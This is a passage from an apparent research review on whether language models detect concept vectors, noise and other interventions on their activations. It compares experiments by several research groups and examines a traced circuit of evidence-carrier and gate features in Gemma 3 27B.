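Intermediate mechanisms are possible, since a detector can respond to a large set of directions. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues traced detection to evidence carriers, which respond along diverse directions and suppress the gate features that produce the model's default answer of "no".

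Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue against a generic account on other grounds. They injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model and measured how much its answers revealed about which one. The answers carried 0.61 bits of information by default and 1.05 bits with an informative prompt, out of a possible 3.17 for perfect identification. They argue that this rules out generic noise as the explanation. The result shows that the content of the injection reaches the output, but it could get there separately from detection. Macar and colleagues found that identification in Gemma relies on mechanisms in later layers that are largely distinct from those for detection.

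### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model's state is unusual on Lindsey's injection trials and only on those. A correct "yes" therefore can't show whether the model responds to interventions on its activations or to any kind of irregularity. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition that leaves the activations alone. Before the usual explanation of the experiment, the prompt includes about twenty sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, can't stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every response.

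In one version, the model could answer only that the researcher had or had not injected a thought. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of gaslight trials, 10.9% of real injections and none of the controls. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also labeled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma's low rate for real injections is partly due to the choice of layer. The search tried layers 32 and 40 but skipped 37, where Macar and colleagues got their best results, and it selected a setting at layer 8. The gap between 48.5% and 10.9% therefore does not mean that prompts disturb Gemma more than injections do.

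There is also an ordinary explanation for the gaslight reports. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and has to choose between "injected thought" and "no injected thought", may pick the first because it is the closer description. The second version of the experiment deals with this by offering "prompt manipulation" as a third answer and telling the model that each type of trial makes up a third of the total. These are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B when the prompt took the form of a conversation:

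| Actual trial | Answers "control" | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt manipulation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reports some kind of manipulation on 78% of real injection trials, compared with 45% of gaslight trials and 34% of controls. On the injection trials, however, it attributes the manipulation to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. A detector of irregular activations would produce this pattern if its output did not indicate the cause. When the prompt was worded as plain instructions, Llama's answers were close to chance and leaned toward "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly answered "control", and Gemma also failed to distinguish the two interventions.

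Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain success on Lindsey's test. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two interventions.

The gaslight trials also provide one of the contexts needed to test μ(c). A prompt that orders the model to think about sushi should raise both the expected and the actual "sushi" activation, leaving little deviation. Gemma's 48.5% is therefore hard to explain with a detector whose baseline follows the context closely. It fits better with a fixed baseline, or with a model that answers from the prompt without using a detector.

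### Noise and dropout

A broad detector should also respond to disturbances without any meaning. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested two such disturbances in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). Dropout sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each entry. The researchers applied one or the other to the output of every attention and MLP layer, at every token of one sentence. Neither favors a particular direction, so neither steers the model toward a particular word.

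Eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters were given two sentences and had to identify which one had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, all of them were right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. Most reached 90% even when the sentence was only three tokens long. To check whether the disturbance simply draws the model toward that sentence whatever the question, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which one was about animals. For the remaining experiments, they used only strengths at which each model still answered at least 95% of such questions correctly.

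A model choosing between two sentences can compare them with each other, so it needs no standard of what is normal. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore also showed models a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" on more than 12.6% of trials. At the strongest disturbances allowed, most said "yes" on at least 66% of trials with dropout and 95.9% with noise, though Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse. When the models were instead asked a question whose answer was "no", such as whether the sentence was in French, the same disturbances never raised the rate of "yes" above 17.1%. The controls also included questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. These partly meet Godet's objection to control questions, because the model does not start from a confident "no" that could hide a shift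 in the logits. The rate of "yes" on these questions mostly reflected each model's bias, and the researchers conclude that a push toward "yes" does not explain the detections.

These results are the best evidence for a detector that is not limited to the directions of familiar concepts. They also count against the simple explanation that models track how likely the text is, because models would then be expected to assign a disturbed sentence a low probability. Fornasiere and colleagues compared the disturbed sentence's probability with that of the undisturbed copy before it, and with the probability it would have had if left alone. For most models it was not lower on either comparison, and the second sentence often became more probable when disturbed. The researchers suggest instead that models track how far the activations lie from the region they normally occupy at a given layer and token,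 but they have not tested this.

The signal seems to contain more than the size of the deviation. When asked which of the two disturbances had been applied to a sentence, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate as either disturbance grew stronger. A score that measured only size would shift the answer toward the same label in both cases. Qwen3-32B almost always answers "dropout" when the choice is between "dropout" and "noise", but it has no strong preference between "masking" and "jitter", and with those labels it identified noise correctly on up to 86.7% of trials. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models couldn't tell the disturbances apart unaided, but improved when the prompt contained labeled examples.

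### Random directions of matched size

A control in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* provides contrary evidence. Zou, Sun and colleagues gave three models a list of ten tokens, injected a concept vector at one token, and asked for that token's position, allowing "none" as an answer. They then replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, three to six times that of the original activation, and made 180,000 of these injections in each model.

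| Model | Concept vectors located | Random vectors located | Any position reported, random vector | Any position reported, no injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Guessing among the ten positions would score 10%. The models scored lower because they usually answered "none", as they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues read this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large enough deviation. They think the mechanism's response depends on what the experimenter injected.

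The contrast between concept vectors and random directions is real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary on separate trials and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best, but they did not filter the random directions. They also chose the layer and strength to suit concept vectors.

The random vectors also influenced which position Qwen and Llama reported, though they did not make either model more likely to report one. Each of the ten positions received equally many injections, so answers unrelated to the injection would be right in 10% of the cases where a model named a position. By the figures in the table, Qwen was right in about 25% of those cases and Llama in 27%.

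Zou and colleagues also tested whether an odd word would have the same effect as an injection. They replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word or a random word, without injecting anything. The models picked out the replaced position on 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, and did not consistently do better with the concept word than with a random one. This rules out the idea that an injection works by making the model misread the token as the concept word. The result is weaker evidence about odd text in general, because in an arbitrary list of tokens a new word is no stranger than the one it replaces.

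### Why the results for meaningless disturbances differ

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It located noise and dropout well but detected few random vectors, so the difference in results must come mostly from the experiments.

The amount of disturbance is one likely reason. Zou and colleagues disturbed a single token at a single layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer across a sentence of typically 15 tokens. If each disturbed activation provides only weak evidence, that evidence can still add up across a whole sentence.

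Detection also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. A model can use the slightest difference when it has to choose between two sentences, but it needs enough evidence to overcome the default when it can say "none". This effect is large in Olmo 3.1 32B, which locates the disturbed sentence almost perfectly when the disturbance is strong but rarely says "yes" when asked about one sentence on its own. At low strengths, it even answered "neither" when the only options were A and B.

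The questions also differed between the two studies. Zou and colleagues asked for the position of an "externally added concept vector", which excludes random directions. Fornasiere and colleagues asked about a perturbation, which could be any change, including a random direction.

Results from Rubin and colleagues support the idea that the task makes the difference, since their test also disturbs a whole sentence and has no "none" option. Half of the vectors behind OLMo's 89.6% were random directions, so the model must have located at least 79% of those. Together, the studies suggest that models are sensitive to almost any disturbance, but much more sensitive to some directions than to others. A small random disturbance is then too weak to change the model's default answer.

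Correct localization is weaker evidence for a comparison with μ(c) than a correct "yes" is. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. In a network with random weights, it was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% after they shuffled the labels. An untrained network hasn't learned what to expect, so the traces that the classifier used can't be a measure of surprise. Attention carries information forward, which is enough for a disturbance to leave traces in later columns. The experiment does not show whether the trained model uses the same traces as the classifier.

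### Seen or injected

Images can also be used to vary the context. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed models an image and asked them to fill in three fields: the main object they saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, which represents an image as 256 tokens in the same residual stream as the text. They injected vectors at either the image tokens or the answer positions, scaling each vector to a fraction of the activation it was added to.

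With a plain gray image, the results depended on both the place and the kind of vector:

| Place | Vector | Relative size | Named as seen | Reported as injected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Concept, from text | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Answer | Random | 0.2 | not applicable | 0% |
| Image, layer 21 | Concept, from images | 0.2 | 46.7% | at most 2% |
| Image, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |

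The same model reports random vectors in one place but not the other. Size may partly explain this, because the random vectors at the image tokens were four times as large relative to the activations. But size does not explain why the model almost never reported visual concept vectors as injections. At layer 5 and a relative size of 0.4, it described seeing the concept in 62% of trials and reported an injection in none.

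These visual vectors are hard to explain if the baseline follows the context closely. Nothing about a gray image makes a pizza likely, so a pizza vector should produce a large deviation, but the model treats it as part of the picture. If there is a comparison at the image tokens, it seems to use a coarse baseline, closer to what pictures in general look like than to what this picture looks like. Concept vectors made from text fit this reading, since a direction that has a meaning at text tokens can be foreign at image tokens. Gemma represents text and images along partly different directions, and at high strength it reported text vectors at image tokens about as often as random ones (50% and 49%).

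A visible object also interferes with detection. When the image showed an object unrelated to the injected concept, reports of an injection at the answer positions fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The simplest version of the hypothesis doesn't predict this drop, because an unrelated concept should still stand out. To find out when the interference arises, the activations at the image tokens were replaced with those of a gray image from a given layer upward. Replacement from layer 15 restored correct reports almost completely. Replacement from layer 25 did not, and the model named the injected concept as visible on 69% to 77% of trials. By that layer, the text positions apparently already carried the information that an object was visible, and the injection determined which object the model named.

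Stronger injections led to the same mistake. As the injection's relative size rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the share of concepts that Gemma named as visible on a gray image rose from 0% to 51%. A larger deviation may be easier to detect, but the model won't necessarily report it as an injection.

Trials that show an image without an injection provide the second test of whether the baseline adjusts to context. A picture of an apple should raise apple-related activations, much as the recipe raised "bread" in the toy example. With the main prompt, Gemma gave only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, many of which showed pictures of the concepts. We would expect this if the baseline took account of the picture. But with a paraphrased prompt, the model reported an injected thought on 93% of the concept images, offering "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The pictures were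 the same, so the wording of the prompt alone determined whether the model reported an ordinary association as an injected thought. Any account based on a deviation needs to allow the prompt to change either the threshold or which internal content the model treats as a candidate.

### Whether anomaly detection counts as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel hold that detecting injections by comparing activations with a baseline would not by itself be introspection in the strong sense. They require second-order computation, in which the network represents something about one of its own representations, for instance that it is abnormal. It isn't enough for one part of the network to take another part's output as input, because every layer does that. They compare the requirement to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain and act on descriptions of the values in its memory,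 as well as use the values themselves.

Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. The rule may be very accurate, and the internal state does cause the report. But the rule doesn't represent the state as a state, just as a metal strip that bends in the heat doesn't represent the temperature. On this view, no number of accurate reports can settle the question. Even a model that passed the three-way test might not meet the condition, since it might recognize injections by a characteristic signature. Conversely, a real monitor of internal states might be unable to distinguish those caused by a prompt from those caused by an injection.

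Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They adopt Lindsey's four criteria and argue that a process that starts this way can meet all of them. The criterion of metacognitive representation excludes a direct mapping from the disturbance to the answer, but they argue that their models have no such mapping. Their evidence is that when they reset certain other attention heads to their uninjected outputs, information about the position of an injection was not enough to make the models report the injection.

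Lindsey's wording supports them, because it allows that the model's internal recognition may capture only one property of the injected thought, such as that it was unusual in the context. A detector of x − μ(c) meets that standard if a report derives from its output. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which notion of introspection to use, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel acknowledge that the researchers they criticize define introspection functionally. But Zou and colleagues' evidence does not answer the threshold-rule example, because a rule can have one stage that measures and another that decides whether to report without either stage representing anything about the network's own processing.

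Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel name three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case. First, the internal signal should generalize in line with its supposed meaning, so a signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Models that report noise and dropout as well as concept vectors partly support this, though nobody has shown that the same signal produces both abilities. Second, the signal should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. If the suspected cue is the length of an activation, researchers should test long activations without an intervention and interventions that leave the length unchanged. Zou and colleagues' random vectors already make length alone an unlikely cue in their three models. Third, the rest of the network should use the signal as information about its own processing, for example by hedging an answer when the signal is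 high. None of the experiments above tests this, because the model only answers questions about the disturbance or about the text and images it is given.

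## A traced circuit in Gemma 3 27B: evidence carriers and gate features

Macar and colleagues looked in Gemma 3 27B for the parts of a mechanism that first registers a disturbance and then controls whether the model reports it. They chose this model partly because Google has released trained transcoders for it. They describe a circuit with two stages. In the layers just after the injection, features called evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. These carriers suppress gate features in later layers, which would otherwise push the model to answer "No".

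The experiments use 500 concept vectors, injected at layer 37 of 62 and usually at strength 4, with 100 trials per concept. Each vector has 5,376 entries, and pairs of vectors are typically dissimilar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.28. An account of the circuit therefore has to explain why many unrelated directions can lead to the same answer, and why 63 of the 500 concepts never do.

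The feature measurements come from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its answer. As in Lindsey's test, the injected vector is present in that token's column. The circuit therefore describes how one column can respond to a vector it already contains.

### The MLP at layer 45

To find which components matter for detection, Macar and colleagues first took injected runs and replaced the output of the MLP or the attention layer, one layer at a time, with its average from clean runs. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop from any single component. They then copied each component's output from an injected run into a clean one, and only the layer 45 MLP raised detection significantly. This MLP also had the largest effect when they injected at layer 29, so its importance doesn't come from being a fixed number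 of layers above the injection.

The detection rates in this test appear to be estimates based on the first token of the answer, which isn't always "Yes" or "No". With "chocolate" injected, Gemma once began with "Oh... oh wow" before it confirmed a detection. The estimate weights the probability of each possible first token by how often full-length answers starting with that token were detections, then adds the results. If 80% of answers starting with "Oh" were detections, a 10% chance of "Oh" would add 8 percentage points. This saves a great deal of computation, but it assumes that the intervention does not change how an answer continues after its first token.

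Resetting any one attention layer had little effect. The researchers also tested the 50 individual heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer. They trained linear classifiers to separate detected from undetected concepts, using the residual stream before and after each head added its output. Adding a head's output lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

These results make a single decisive attention head unlikely, but attention could still matter. When one attention layer loses its response to the injection, the others can still supply the same information. The classifiers also test only whether a head helps separate detected from undetected concepts, so they wouldn't identify a head that carries information about the injection equally well for both. As the injection gets stronger, the last tokens of the prompt attend more to the injected tokens and less to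 the marker that opens the text, but this happens for the 20 least detected concepts as well as for the 20 most detected. Macar and colleagues leave the role of attention open.

### Finding features that promote "No"

The transcoders divide each MLP layer into about 262,000 features. To find the ones that matter for the answer, Macar and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which measures how strongly a feature's own output favors one word over another:

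score = a × d · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and u_Yes and u_No are the directions that the model's final step uses to compute the two logits. To use invented numbers, if a feature has an activation of 2,000 and each unit of activation lowers the "Yes" logit by 0.002 relative to the "No" logit, its score is −4. The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate gates.

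The score measures only a feature's direct contribution to the output, so it tends to highlight the last stage of a decision. A component that acts through later layers can have a tiny score and still be essential. In a comment on the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, another researcher describes an attention head in Qwen3-8B that accounts for less than 1% of the direct attribution, even though the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on it.

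The highest-ranked gate is L45 F9959 (feature 9,959 in layer 45). In ordinary text it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". Another high-ranked gate, L50 F167, is active before "no" in set phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". Nobody is denying anything in those phrases, so this feature seems to represent the upcoming word "no" rather than a judgment that something is absent.

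The researchers selected the gates for promoting "No", so the finding is how they respond to injections. L45 F9959 is most active when there is no injection, and it weakens as the injection grows, whether the experimenter adds the concept vector or subtracts it. A plot of its activation against injection strength, from negative to positive, looks like an upside-down V. The correlation between the feature's activation and the size of the injection is −0.851. Two other top gates behave the same way, with correlations of −0.617 for L45 F74631 and −0.872 for L50 F167.

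### Resetting the gates

Macar and colleagues then "ablated" the gates on 100 randomly chosen concepts, with 10 trials each, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This sounds backward, since removing features that promote "No" should produce more detections. But ablating a feature here means resetting it to its clean value, which for a gate is high. If a gate stands at 4,000 in the clean run and 2,000 in the injected run (invented numbers again), the correction is

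(4,000 − 2,000) · d

and it restores the push toward "No" that the injection had taken away. Resetting fewer than 200 features in this way removes about three-quarters of the model's detections.

The reverse patch starts from a clean run and lowers the gates to the values they have under injection. The model then reports an injection on up to 25.1% of trials, without any injection having taken place. It otherwise makes no false reports on this prompt, so the gates alone reproduce nearly two-thirds of the normal detection rate. This is strong evidence for the role of so few features, but other parts of the network account for more than a third of the effect.

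Resetting the gates reduces the model's ability to name the concept much less than it reduces detection. When the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves, the model named the right concept on 46.2% of trials with the gates reset, down from 57.7% without the reset. This is also evidence that the resets don't lower detection simply by making the model incoherent.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same interventions on the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes". Resetting them did not meaningfully change the detection rate, and patching them into clean runs produced almost no detections. An injection therefore seems to lead to "Yes" mainly by weakening "No". The comparison also shows that intervening on 200 features with a large direct effect on the answer is not enough by itself to change it.

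### How carriers can produce an inverted V

A transcoder feature responds to a weighted sum of its input, so a gate that received the injected vector directly and weakened for a "bread" vector would strengthen for its negative. To weaken for both, the gate needs input from intermediate features that each respond to one of the two vectors.

A small example shows how this works. Let x be the amount of injection along some line. One carrier responds to positive values and one to negative values:

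P = max(0, x)
N = max(0, −x)

The gate starts at 10 and loses 2 for every unit of either carrier. The "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is 5 minus the gate:

G = max(0, 10 − 2P − 2N)
Yes − No = 5 − G

| Injection x | Carrier P | Carrier N | Gate G | Yes − No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +3 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| +2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| +4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | +3 |

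The gate column rises to 10 and falls again, although each carrier responds in only one direction. At x = +4, resetting P to its clean value of 0 returns the gate to 10 and the answer to "no". Resetting the gate directly also returns the answer to "no".

An injection at right angles to this line leaves both carriers at 0, and the model outputs a denial. Detecting injections in more directions requires more carriers. Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma has enough to cover much of the space of possible disturbances, though not evenly. Many carriers can also each lower the gate by a small amount. Suppose that, in place of P, 1,000 carriers each subtract 0.008 from the gate at x = +4, together lowering it from 10 to 2. Resetting one of them moves the gate from 2 to 2.008, which no experiment on the model's answers would detect.

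Normalization could also produce an inverted V. Gemma rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each MLP, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the stream, including whatever keeps the gate active. An injection as long as the stream and at right angles to it would shrink the rest to 71% of its former size, and so would the injection's negative. Part of the gates' decline could therefore come from the injection's length alone, so showing that carriers contribute requires intervening on them.

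### Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues searched layers 38 to 61 for features that meet four conditions:

- The feature's activation rises with the size of the injection.
- It correlates with detection.
- It correlates with forced identification, the naming of the concept after a supplied "yes".
- The feature's decoder direction points against the direction that a top gate reads from the residual stream, so that activity in the feature lowers the gate.

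About 441,000 features qualified, roughly 7% of the 6.3 million in those layers. The second and third conditions exclude little as stated, because they require only a nonzero correlation. The strongest carriers cluster at layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

Some carriers have an obvious link to the injected concept. One for geological terms responds to "granite", and one for astronomical phenomena responds to "constellations". Others respond to many concepts. A feature for interjections and informal turns of phrase is among the top carriers for "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations". This mixture could help explain how unrelated vectors affect the same gates, since each vector activates some carriers of its own and some that it shares with other vectors.

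The researchers tested the link between carriers and gates directly, using six concepts injected at strength 4. With the carriers intact, the activation of the gate L45 F9959 was between about 1,700 and 2,300. When the researchers reset all the carriers to their clean values, it rose to between about 3,800 and 5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers had a substantial effect, whereas resetting features with weak estimated links to the gate changed almost nothing. The other two gates gave similar results. The carriers therefore suppress the gates during an injection, though the rescaling of the residual stream may also contribute.

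The carriers lower the gate for "trees", which the model nearly always reports, and lower it less for "monuments", which the model never reports. On this account, the model misses an injected concept because the carriers respond but their combined effect on the gates is too weak. Other upstream features raise the gate during an injection, and it falls further when the researchers reset them. Macar and colleagues call these features suppressors because they work against detection, even though they raise the gate.

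The carriers' effect on the model's answers is real but diffuse:

| Features | Detection after resetting them in injected runs | Detection after patching them into clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| About 441,000 carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% |

Resetting 441,000 features removes a large part of the later MLPs' response to the injection, so a fall in detection is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the carriers in particular. Forced identification also falls from 57.7% to 38.3%, a larger drop than with the gates, which makes sense if many carriers represent the content of the injection.

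The patching result is a bigger problem for a simple chain from carriers to gates. If only the carriers suppressed the gates, copying all the carriers into a clean run should suppress the gates as much as an injection does, and produce at least as many detections as patching the gates. It produces fewer than half as many, so something else must help suppress the gates. One candidate is the injected vector itself, which remains in the residual stream and may point against some gates. Other candidates are attention, the rescaling of the stream, and activity that the transcoders fail to capture.

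Interventions are needed to tell whether features that become active when a model detects an injected concept also cause the detection. *SAE Features Aren't Causal* reports 11 such features in Gemma 3 4B, found with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features much as transcoders do. Ablating all 11 did not reduce detection, and activating them without an injection did not cause false reports. This is compatible with the circuit in Gemma 3 27B, where no small group of evidence carriers has much effect on detection and the features that promote "Yes" have none. The search would also miss gate features, because an injection makes those less active.

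### The attribution graph for "Bread"

The interventions above test groups of features that the researchers picked beforehand. To check the circuit in a second way, Macar and colleagues developed steering attribution, which estimates how much of an injection's total effect on the answer passes through each feature. It multiplies two derivatives. With s for the injection strength, A for the feature's activation and L for the target, such as the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, the contribution is

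(∂A/∂s) × (∂L/∂A)

The first factor is how much the feature changes when the injection becomes slightly stronger. The second is how much the target changes when the feature does. Their product is zero if the feature doesn't respond to the injection or doesn't influence the answer, even if the other factor is large.

A gate's contribution to the target is the product of two negative numbers. If one more unit of injection strength lowers the gate's activation by 500, and each unit of activation lowers the target by 0.002, the contribution is (−500) × (−0.002) = +1. A feature that promotes "No" therefore counts as a positive contributor to "yes", because the injection weakens it.

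Everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the residual stream. The contributions of all the stream's features at one layer, across all token positions, plus the contribution of the part of the stream that the features fail to reconstruct, therefore add up to the injection's total effect. The derivatives change as the injection grows, so the researchers add up the products in small steps from zero to full strength, then divide by the total change in the target to get each feature's share of the effect. A similar calculation for pairs of features estimates how much of one feature's effect passes through another. These estimates supply the connections in a graph from the injection to the answer.

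The graph for "Bread", which uses a strength of 6.1, starts at layer 37 with several residual-stream features. One represents food preferences and descriptions of meals, while others have no particular connection to bread. Both kinds feed into evidence carriers in the middle layers, and from there the strongest paths converge on L45 F9959. When contributions are summed over whole layers, the MLP at layer 45 makes a large positive contribution for many concepts, and the MLP at layer 38 contributes for several.

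Steering attribution ranks F9959 highest. This is a useful check because the method follows an injection's effect through the whole network, whereas the original ranking considered only a feature's direct effect on the logits. The check is not fully independent, since both methods use the same transcoders. Steering attribution also gives more weight to attention than the layer-by-layer resets did, with positive contributions at layers 39 and 61. Both results can be right, because attribution measures what a component contributes while everything else is also responding to the injection, and a reset measures what the model loses when the remaining components can compensate.

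### Predicting which concepts the model reports

Macar and colleagues compared three ways of predicting each concept's detection rate. If later layers only passed the injected vector along, a linear prediction from the vector should be about as accurate as one from the features those layers compute. Each prediction is scored by R², the share of the variation in detection rate between concepts that it accounts for, measured on concepts left out of the fitting.

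| Basis of the prediction | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Projection on the mean-difference direction | 0.309 |
| The whole concept vector | 0.444 |
| 4,500 transcoder features in layers 38 to 61 | 0.624 |

The order is the same when the task is only to sort concepts into successes and failures. A randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 89.8% of the time using the features, 85.7% using the concept vector, and 82.2% using the projection.

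The prompt stays nearly the same, so the injected vector largely determines what the later features do. The features' advantage therefore suggests that the layers between the injection and the answer compute something that a weighted sum of the vector's entries does not capture. This is consistent with a circuit of carriers and gates, but also with many other circuits. The features come from layers up to 61, the last one, where some of them presumably help produce the answer, so we would expect them to predict it.

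### How far the evidence reaches

The gates track the size of an injection much better than whether the model reports it. For L45 F9959, the correlation with detection is −0.228, so a linear prediction would explain about 5% of the variance. The correlations for the other two gates are −0.326 and −0.271. These weak correlations are consistent with the intervention results, because each gate is one of up to 200 and the answer may change only when their combined effect falls below a threshold, which would weaken any linear correlation. But F9959 alone is a poor predictor of whether Gemma will say "yes". The differences between concepts must come largely from other features, or from how many gates weaken together.

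It is also unclear whether the gates are specific to questions about injections. The text that activates them suggests that they promote "no" in general. If an injection suppresses them regardless of the question, it should also weaken a correct "no" to a factual question. Suppressed gates could explain why, in *Introspection or entropy?*, answers shifted most on the questions with the most confident "no". They could not explain why injection also weakened a correct "yes" in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, unless similar features promote "yes" by default on such questions. Recording F9959's activation while an injected model answers factual questions would show whether its suppression depends on the question.

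*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* makes the strongest published criticism of the method. Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's computation. They also object to picking components by a cutoff on an attribution score and to using another language model to grade free-form answers. Their study avoids all three by intervening on the model's attention heads and reading the answer from the logits of a fixed set of labels.

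The objection to transcoders applies most strongly to the description of the circuit. A different transcoder might split the same activity into different features, and the count of 441,000 carriers, the labels and the division into two stages all depend on that split. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels from examples of text that activated each feature, which adds another step of interpretation. The fall from 39.5% to 10.1% is an effect on the real model, and the result for the whole layer 45 MLP does not depend on transcoders.

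GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer was a coherent claim of detection, but this grading matters less for the main comparisons. Errors that affected all conditions equally could shift the rates, but could hardly explain the 29-percentage-point drop when the gates are reset. A bias related to style is harder to rule out, because Gemma's successful answers tend to be exuberant. With "garlic" injected, for example, it reported a "pungent little fellow" before confirming an injected thought. If an intervention made the answers calmer as well as changing their content, the judge might respond to both changes.

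Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model because, according to Macar and colleagues, good transcoders are expensive to train and few open models have them. They checked the circuit in Gemma before assistant training and in a version with its tendency to refuse requests removed, but those are variants of the same network. It is unknown whether Qwen3-235B, which passes many of the same behavioral tests, uses carriers and gates.

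### Certain directions or an expectation from context

The carriers and gates together form some kind of detector, but it is less clear whether they compare the activations with what the context predicts. Lindsey argued that the real mechanism needs a baseline that depends on the prompt. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers supply each feature's baseline from its value in the clean run, which the network cannot access. To make the comparison itself, the circuit would need a feature that carries an estimate of the normal value, and Macar and colleagues have not identified one.

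The traced circuit seems to respond to a large set of directions rather than to whatever is unexpected in context. A carrier that responds to geological terms should also respond to an ordinary paragraph about rocks, where such terms are expected. An injection may differ from ordinary text mainly in degree. At strength 4, the experimenters take the difference between the residual stream on a request about granite and on an average request, and add four times that difference. Carriers with fixed thresholds could have little effect on the gates at normal levels and suppress them at four times those levels, without estimating what the context makes likely. Gemma's detection rate drops to 10.8% at strength 2, which is consistent with this.

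After removing the mean-difference direction from the vectors of detected concepts, the researchers took the three main directions in which those vectors still vary. These run roughly from casual to formal language, from concrete to abstract, and from emotions to careers. Pushing the activations far enough either way along any of these directions makes Gemma report an injection.

Some of Gemma's failures do suggest a role for context. It never reports "irony", "skepticism" or "mirrors", which fit easily into a conversation about whether an AI can observe its own mind. With "irony" injected, it denied any injected thought but added that it felt like "a character in a philosophical joke". Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a concept as a natural continuation of its reasoning. A detector that compared activations with context would then have less of a mismatch to detect.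 But Gemma also never reports "silk" or "pillows", which are unrelated to the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns on almost the same prompt.

Another result points to something like a novelty signal. Steering Gemma along the mean-difference direction on ordinary prompts made its answers more assertive but not more surprised. The researchers also computed the difference between detected and undetected concepts in the residual stream at layer 45, after seven layers had processed the injections. Steering along that direction made the answers both more assertive and markedly more surprised. Those seven layers therefore added something that the concept vectors lack. It could represent a mismatch with the context or a tendency toward exclamations, which the interjection features among the carriers would also produce.

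Gemma often reports an injection when a prompt only tells it to obsess over a concept. If the same circuit produces these reports, they already count against the idea that it closely compares activations with the context. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel cite the work on Gemma as a first step toward the mechanistic evidence they ask for, but no experiment has yet combined their prompts with the gate measurements. If the activation of gate L45 F9959 also falls on the obsession prompt, the circuit responds to strongly active concepts wherever they come from. If it stays high, the reports must have another source.

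To compare a concept with its context, the circuit would also need features that cancel the carriers' effect when the concept is expected, for example by keeping gate activation high when "granite" is active in a text about rocks. The features that increase gate activation during an injection are natural candidates, but experiments have so far measured them only on the injection prompt, where nothing makes granite likely.

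## Reading stored states through attention

The circuit in Gemma 3 27B can explain how one column responds to a vector it already contains. Some models also answer correctly from a column that never received the vector, so the answer must draw on keys and values that the injection altered at earlier tokens, because no other route exists. The second hypothesis is that detection depends mainly on a later token reading these stored states and comparing them with something else, such as the word the model went on to write. Whether the model makes this comparison is in doubt. The evidence for it is good when someone else has written a word into the model's reply, but thin when the question is whether a thought was injected.

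### What a later token can reach

An attention head in a given layer works with the residual stream as it enters that layer, both in its own column and in every earlier one. Leaving aside normalization and position information, its score for reading token t from token T is

score(T, t) = h_T · W h_t

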